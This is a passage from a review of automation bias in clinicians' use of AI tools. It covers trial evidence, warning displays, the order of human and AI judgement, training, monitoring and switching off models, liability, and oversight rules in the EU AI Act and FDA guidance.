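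Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians performed seven percentage points better with AI than alone, but some teams did worse, and fewer than half beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

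These averages cannot show how much automation bias occurred, because the same net gain is possible whether bad advice led clinicians to abandon few correct answers or many. Comparing the clinician-AI team with the AI alone cannot show this either, because the team can do worse than the AI when the clinician rejects good advice, even if she never follows bad advice.

Seven points is also not a good estimate of the benefit in real care. In their separate review of 140 studies, Strong and colleagues found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task. Of 26 studies on treatment decisions, only four defined success by what happened to patients in real care. About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive results, but some of those results concerned only whether staff accepted the tool.

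The way researchers score performance can also favour the AI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians to write treatment plans for difficult cases in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. The physicians' average score was 53.4 out of 100 without help and 66.3 with an AI tool. The tool's own plans scored 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help. The score measured how many of an expert panel's requirements each plan covered. A physician who left out a precaution she considered obvious would lose points, even though her patient might have received the same care.

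*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a more optimistic explanation for the disappointing results of human–AI teams. It re-analyses 74 studies from many fields and argues that their designs paid too little attention to human learning. A clinician who uses a tool for a year might learn when to overrule it, which she could not do in an hour-long experiment. But she can learn this only if she finds out when the tool was wrong, and in radiology she may find out late or never.

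### Error rates in practice and in experiments

In many of the experiments described earlier, a quarter to a half of the advice was wrong. In the Kenyan review, 4.2% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, even a clinician who always followed the bad advice would change only 21 answers per 1,000 from right to wrong, assuming she would have been right on her own in half the cases where the advice was bad.

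Some error rates in practice are higher. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs and found factual error rates of about 26% to 36% in documentation, although its overall quality had improved. The Kenyan figure also covers only advice that came with red alerts, and the panel compared that advice with what the officer had recorded. If the officer typed the wrong symptom, GPT-4o's advice could fit the record and still be wrong for the patient.

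In screening, software is wrong much more often when it marks a mammogram than when it leaves one unmarked. Adding the two rates in MASAI's standard group gives about 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women. If software failed to mark one in five of these, a radiologist would see an unmarked cancer about once in 740 mammograms. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, nine of the 60 sets of films, or about one in seven, showed an unmarked cancer. False marks are common in practice, so radiologists in screening programmes learn to distrust marks and trust their absence, but in an experiment they have reason to doubt both.

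### What incident reports can add

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial attributed none of the serious events, which included six deaths, to AI Consult. But with about 4,700 patients in the AI group, the true rate of serious harm from the tool could still be as high as one in 1,600, or more than 600 patients over a million visits.

Incident reports, in which staff describe errors and near misses, can cover far more patients than a trial. They are most useful for visible faults, such as a warning attached to the wrong patient's record. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. Staff noticed and corrected the error, and the researchers recorded 45 violations of the trial's rules because of it. Incident reports can also describe the steps that led to an error, which a trial's average results do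 not show.

Automation bias is much harder to report. A radiologist who dismisses a shadow because the software did not mark it usually does not know she has made a mistake. If the patient is diagnosed with cancer a year later, a colleague may report a missed tumour without knowing what the software had displayed. The mistake would then be recorded like any other reader error.

Investigators cannot tell how common an error is by counting reports. If one hospital files 30 reports about an AI tool and another files three, the first may have more errors, more patients or staff who are more willing to report. Reports also leave out the errors that a tool prevented. If each report were linked to a log of the software's output, such as the MedLog records described in the previous section, investigators could check what the clinician had seen and find other patients for whom the software produced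 the same output.

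## Countermeasures and legal duties

Hospitals can try to prevent these errors by changing what the software shows clinicians and when, what clinicians know about the software, or how the hospital tests and supervises it. Researchers have tested a few of these measures in randomised trials, mostly using written cases. Nearly all the measures take up clinicians' time, although the software was often meant to save it.

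### A traffic light on the advice

The team that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice in an earlier study in Pakistan has since tested a warning display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had training in LLMs, at least ten hours according to the ClinicalTrialsFinder page with the same title as the paper.

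One group saw only the recommendations. The other also received a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The first part of the nudge told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), so that they would know roughly what to expect. The second part showed a numerical accuracy rating and a red-to-green traffic light for each case. The researchers produced both by averaging the output of three LLMs from different families.

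Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points per case. In the team's first trial, physicians who received planted errors scored 14 points lower over six cases than those who received none, so the nudge may have prevented about half of such a loss. That comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians.

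The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing. It could even mislead physicians, because ChatGPT's 90% score on test questions is a poor guide to a set of cases in which half the advice is wrong.

### When the light is wrong

The traffic light is itself an automated output, and physicians could rely on it too much. The average score in the trial does not show what they do when it is wrong. Suppose that an LLM gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and that the light is red for 80% of the wrong advice and 10% of the correct advice:

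| | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Advice correct | 90 | 810 |

A green light lowers the chance that the advice is wrong from 10% to 2.4%, so a physician would be right to check that advice less. But suppose she would follow 40% of the wrong advice without a light, 10% under a red light and 70% under a green one. Of 100 wrong recommendations, the light reduces the number she follows from 40 to 22. Among the 20 patients whose wrong advice got a green light, however, it raises the number of errors from 8 to 14. At these rates, a light that caught fewer than half of the wrong recommendations would cause more errors than it prevented. She may also reject some of the 90 correct recommendations that got a red light.

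How often the light fails depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If three models each overlook 20% of errors, all three will overlook the same error less than 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 20% of the time if they always fail together. Using different families of model should help, but the trial may still have made the light look more reliable than it is, because researchers planted the errors and the other models had no particular reason to share them. Errors that ChatGPT makes itself, perhaps because much of the medical text it learned from is out of date, are more likely to be missed by models that learned from similar text. A better test would use ChatGPT's own errors and deliberately show some physicians the wrong light.

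The light costs three additional model runs per question and a moment of the physician's attention. That compares well with asking her to read an explanation, which may not protect her anyway. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in AI but may also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations. (Selective prediction, which hides doubtful outputs altogether, has the drawback that clinicians may take a hidden score as a sign of no disease.)

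### Asking the clinician or the AI first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that the user has to think before she can accept an answer. Its simplest form is to withhold the AI's output until she has recorded her own judgement. This should protect her from ending her search early or adopting the AI's answer as her starting point. In the earlier evidence from mammography, searching before seeing the marks helped laboratory participants but did not protect Alberdi's readers.

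Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. The 70 US physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The researchers had instructed a version of GPT-4 to present its analysis alongside the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered first with ordinary resources such as Google, then saw the AI's analysis and kept or revised their answers.

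Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's output and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

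This result does not show whether judging a case first without AI protects physicians against wrong advice. The AI was more accurate than the physicians and its output contained no planted errors, so anything that made physicians keep their own answers would tend to lower their scores. Among those who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, usually by one point out of four. The 75% also came from this group's first answers, so there was no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

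Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their design, because an earlier trial by Goh's group used the same cases with ordinary GPT-4 and found almost no benefit. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience may explain part of the difference.

A physician who answers first can also influence the AI. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, although the researchers had told the model to disregard those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% when the AI did. What seems to be an independent second opinion may therefore partly repeat the physician's own. Developers could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives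 her answer, then hiding the result until she has finished.

The group that answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that would add 19 to 31 minutes a day.

Whether this time is well spent depends on the accuracy of the AI. Take the earlier hypothetical clinician, who is right in 80% of cases and has a RAIR and an RSR of 60%. Suppose that committing to an answer first makes her resist 80% of wrong advice, but adopt only 50% of correct advice:

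| Accuracy of the AI | Final accuracy with her usual habits | Final accuracy after committing first |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| 95% | 89.8% | 88.7% |

Recording her own judgment before seeing the AI's advice would help the clinician considerably with the weakest AI and slightly reduce her accuracy with the best one. A hospital with an accurate AI could still prefer this approach if it helps clinicians maintain their skills, but nobody has shown that it does.

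### Training

Both trials by Qazi and colleagues recruited only physicians who had already taken a course on LLMs, so the trials cannot show how many errors the courses prevented, if any.

General warnings are unlikely to be enough. They mainly correct overtrust, but the students in Skitka's study followed their aid's wrong instructions even though they thought it less reliable than it was. Teaching clinicians where a particular product fails seems more promising. A radiologist who has seen 20 harmless vessel variations that the software marked as aneurysms would know what to look for in the next one. For this training to work, feedback would have to come quickly.

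Even immediate feedback may not be enough, since no one has shown that it made Choudhury's participants better at recognising wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for appropriate trust instead of more trust. A course should therefore measure how often clinicians reject wrong advice and how often they accept correct advice. A course that only taught suspicion could increase the rejection of wrong advice while making patients worse off.

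Training also takes a lot of working time. A 20-hour course for 500 physicians takes 10,000 hours, or nearly six full-time years. A randomised trial comparing trained and untrained physicians on the same mixture of right and wrong advice would take far fewer hours and would show whether the course was worth running.

### Testing a model silently

In a silent trial, such as Dutta's in Boston, a model runs on current patients' data, but clinicians don't see its output. The hospital can measure the model's accuracy and also count how many alerts each ward would receive.

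Silent trials have to run long enough to estimate a model's sensitivity precisely. If a hospital screens 1,000 patients a month for a condition that 2% have, it will see 20 cases in the first month. If the model catches 16 of them, its true sensitivity could be from 58% to 92%. After six months at the same rate, the range would be 72% to 86%. During those months, though, some patients go without alerts that might have helped them.

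A silent trial also does not measure how clinicians will respond to alerts. For that, the hospital needs a second stage that shows alerts on randomly chosen wards and compares them with wards where the model still runs silently. The comparison would reveal both missed patients and any benefit to patients on the wards with alerts. The silent wards would also provide records that the model had not influenced, which developers need for retraining.

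### Fewer and better-aimed alerts

Removing alerts is safest when they do not distinguish patients in danger from the rest. For example, the Bern intensive care unit stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians. Noori and colleagues found that these alarms occurred at nearly the same rate in patients who later had circulatory or respiratory failure as in patients who stayed stable, so withholding them lost little information.

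Other alerts, such as the painkiller warnings described earlier, are harder to remove. Judging by the override rates, roughly three fifths of those warnings concerned patients who had taken such a drug before. A hospital that stopped warnings for these patients would eliminate most of the interruptions but lose more than a third of the warnings that clinicians acted on. It could instead show these warnings as a note beside the prescription that does not halt the doctor's work, though she might miss it more often.

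A hospital that removes alerts should check a sample of the affected patients and count how many needed treatment they did not get. A low override rate is not a good target for these changes.

### Logging, monitoring and switching off

An entry in MedLog, the logging format described earlier, can record a model's inputs and outputs, the person or program that called the model, the intermediate steps of its calculation and any user feedback. MedLog creates an entry even if the model crashes before producing an output.

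A log entry does not prove that a clinician read the output. Several people care for each patient on a hospital ward, so it may be unclear who acted on an alert. The patient's outcome may also be stored in a different system months later. Complete records take up space and contain sensitive data. Noori and colleagues suggest storing short entries for every use and detailed ones only for a sample or for higher-risk cases.

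Monitoring helps only if the hospital has decided in advance what result would lead it to turn the model off. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and each month reviewers check 100 cases without seeing its output. The hospital suspends the model if they find 17 or more errors. If the model were still 90% accurate, they would find that many in about one month in 50. If its accuracy had fallen to 80%, they would find that many in the first month about four times out of five. At ten minutes per case, the review would take about 17 hours a month.

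The right accuracy threshold depends on who uses the model. In the earlier example, an aid used by one clinician did net harm if its accuracy was below 73%, but for a specialist the threshold was 93%. Recorded outcomes are a poor substitute for reviewers' judgments of accuracy, because successful treatment can make a good model look inaccurate.

Turning off an AI model also carries risks. When the University of Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts, a nurse who did not know this could have taken the absence of alerts to mean that patients showed no signs of sepsis. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors who are used to AI may search less well without it. A hospital therefore has to tell staff when a model is off, and may need extra staff until everyone is used to working without it.

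### What jurors make of a second look

A radiologist deciding whether to reject an AI's finding may wonder how a court would judge her decision. Michael Bruno, a radiologist quoted in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, thinks liability risk could hinder both the development of AI and the quality of care.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bruno, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether blame depends on when a radiologist reads a scan relative to seeing the AI's result. They gave 282 mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case in which the radiologist did not report an abnormality that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of the jurors faulted the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist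 had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may have seen the single reading as passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding, so jurors more likely thought that someone who disagreed with a warning should have looked harder.

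Even with two readings, more than half of the jurors blamed the radiologist. This could push clinicians to agree with the AI. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, the flag is evidence against her. If she follows a false flag, the patient has an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. In the first section's example of 1,000 chest X-rays, only 9 of the software's 108 flags were correct. A radiologist who followed every flag to protect herself would send 99 healthy people for further tests. A log of each flag and override can help improve safety, but it could also strengthen the incentive to agree with the AI if lawyers can obtain it.

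Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong may reduce the pressure. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said people in the team's other experiments were more sympathetic when they knew the AI's error rate. In the X-ray example, a lawyer could point out that 92% of the flags were false.

The experiment does not show that reading twice makes radiologists more accurate. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers expect it to reduce anchoring and automation bias, but only in theory. AJMC notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality. People who read a short description on their own may judge differently from a jury that has heard experts and debated the verdict.

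If a radiologist spends four minutes on each film and one more on a second reading, she reads 48 films in four hours instead of 60. The other 12 patients wait longer, and any of them could have an urgent problem. She could save most of that time by reading every film before the AI's marks appear, then looking again only where the AI disagrees with her. But she would still lose whatever time the marks would have saved her during the first reading.

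### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, mentions automation bias by name. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (usually the developer) must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
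- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The article does not require anyone to show that the people overseeing the system detect its errors. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, it generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but there is no such requirement for a medical diagnosis.

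The results for trained physicians in Qazi's first trial suggest that awareness is a weak safeguard. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A developer can put a warning in the manual but cannot control how many scans a hospital expects a radiologist to read in an hour.

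These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which are mostly stand-alone, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The law firm CMS confirms that medical devices belong to the second group.

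Most AI medical devices will count as high-risk because they need an assessment by an independent body before sale, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted developers to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026), but it did not get its way. It still might, because a European Commission proposal to revise medical device law would stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to these products, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. If legislators adopt the proposal before August 2028, Article 14 may never bind medical devices in its present form.

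The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. The Act originally required providers and organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The European Union cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason. It is not known how much training reduces automation bias, or therefore how much protection patients have lost.

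### Automation bias in US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration considers automation bias when deciding which software to regulate. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains which products fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. The latest version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one the agency had issued three weeks earlier.

Software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a device. The first excludes anything that analyses a medical image, so programs that mark X-rays are always devices. The fourth requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA discusses automation bias under this criterion, mentioning errors of both commission and omission. It argues that the bias increases in urgent situations because the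 user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails this criterion. For example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke may avoid regulation, but one that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours remains a device.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The agency could have cited more recent research on clinicians, but that research only partly supports its claim that urgency increases automation bias. In Rosbach's study, pathology experts relied more on the AI under time pressure but did not abandon correct judgements more often.

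The FDA wants developers to describe in plain language how they built and tested their software, point out missing data, and put the most relevant information first to avoid information overload. However, for software it does not regulate, the FDA does not check before sale whether clinicians review the basis for a recommendation.

The 2026 guidance relaxes the 2022 version's requirement that exempt software offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now intends not to enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge this. The old rule may have given little protection against automation bias. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong top diagnosis far more often when it came with four alternatives than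 when it stood alone.

### The case for and against human oversight

Both sets of rules depend on a person who can notice that the software is wrong. A doctor may have information that the software lacks, such as that her patient cannot climb stairs or looks much worse than his test results suggest. She can also catch simple mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and corrected the error after a physician pointed it out. A clinician can also refuse a dangerous recommendation immediately, whereas a monitoring committee may not meet for a month.

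But she can do this only if she examines the case herself. AHRQ notes that hospitals often buy AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. They may also scrutinise an answer less if it confirms what they already suspected. According to Noori and colleagues, the FDA has emphasised that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee everything that generative AI produces.

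The effort needed to catch each error also grows as models improve. Suppose one in 100 drafted messages contains an error, and reviewers catch half of these. They must read 200 drafts for each error they catch, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes per draft. That is worthwhile if the error is a tenfold overdose, but probably not if it is the wrong room number in an appointment letter.

Some critics would move responsibility from the individual to the institution. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by Green that would require institutions to justify and evaluate their use of an AI system, subject to democratic review and approval. In a hospital, managers might have to show that clinicians catch enough of a model's errors before relying on their oversight. The hospital could be held responsible if it had given a radiologist only 30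 seconds to check each scan.

Institutional oversight cannot replace the clinician, because no committee can foresee every patient's circumstances, such as whether they live up a flight of stairs. The hospital can still decide which AI outputs need a clinician's full attention and reduce the clinician's other work accordingly. For example, if a model is much less accurate on X-rays from portable machines, the hospital can switch it off for those images instead of expecting each radiologist to remember the weakness during a night shift.
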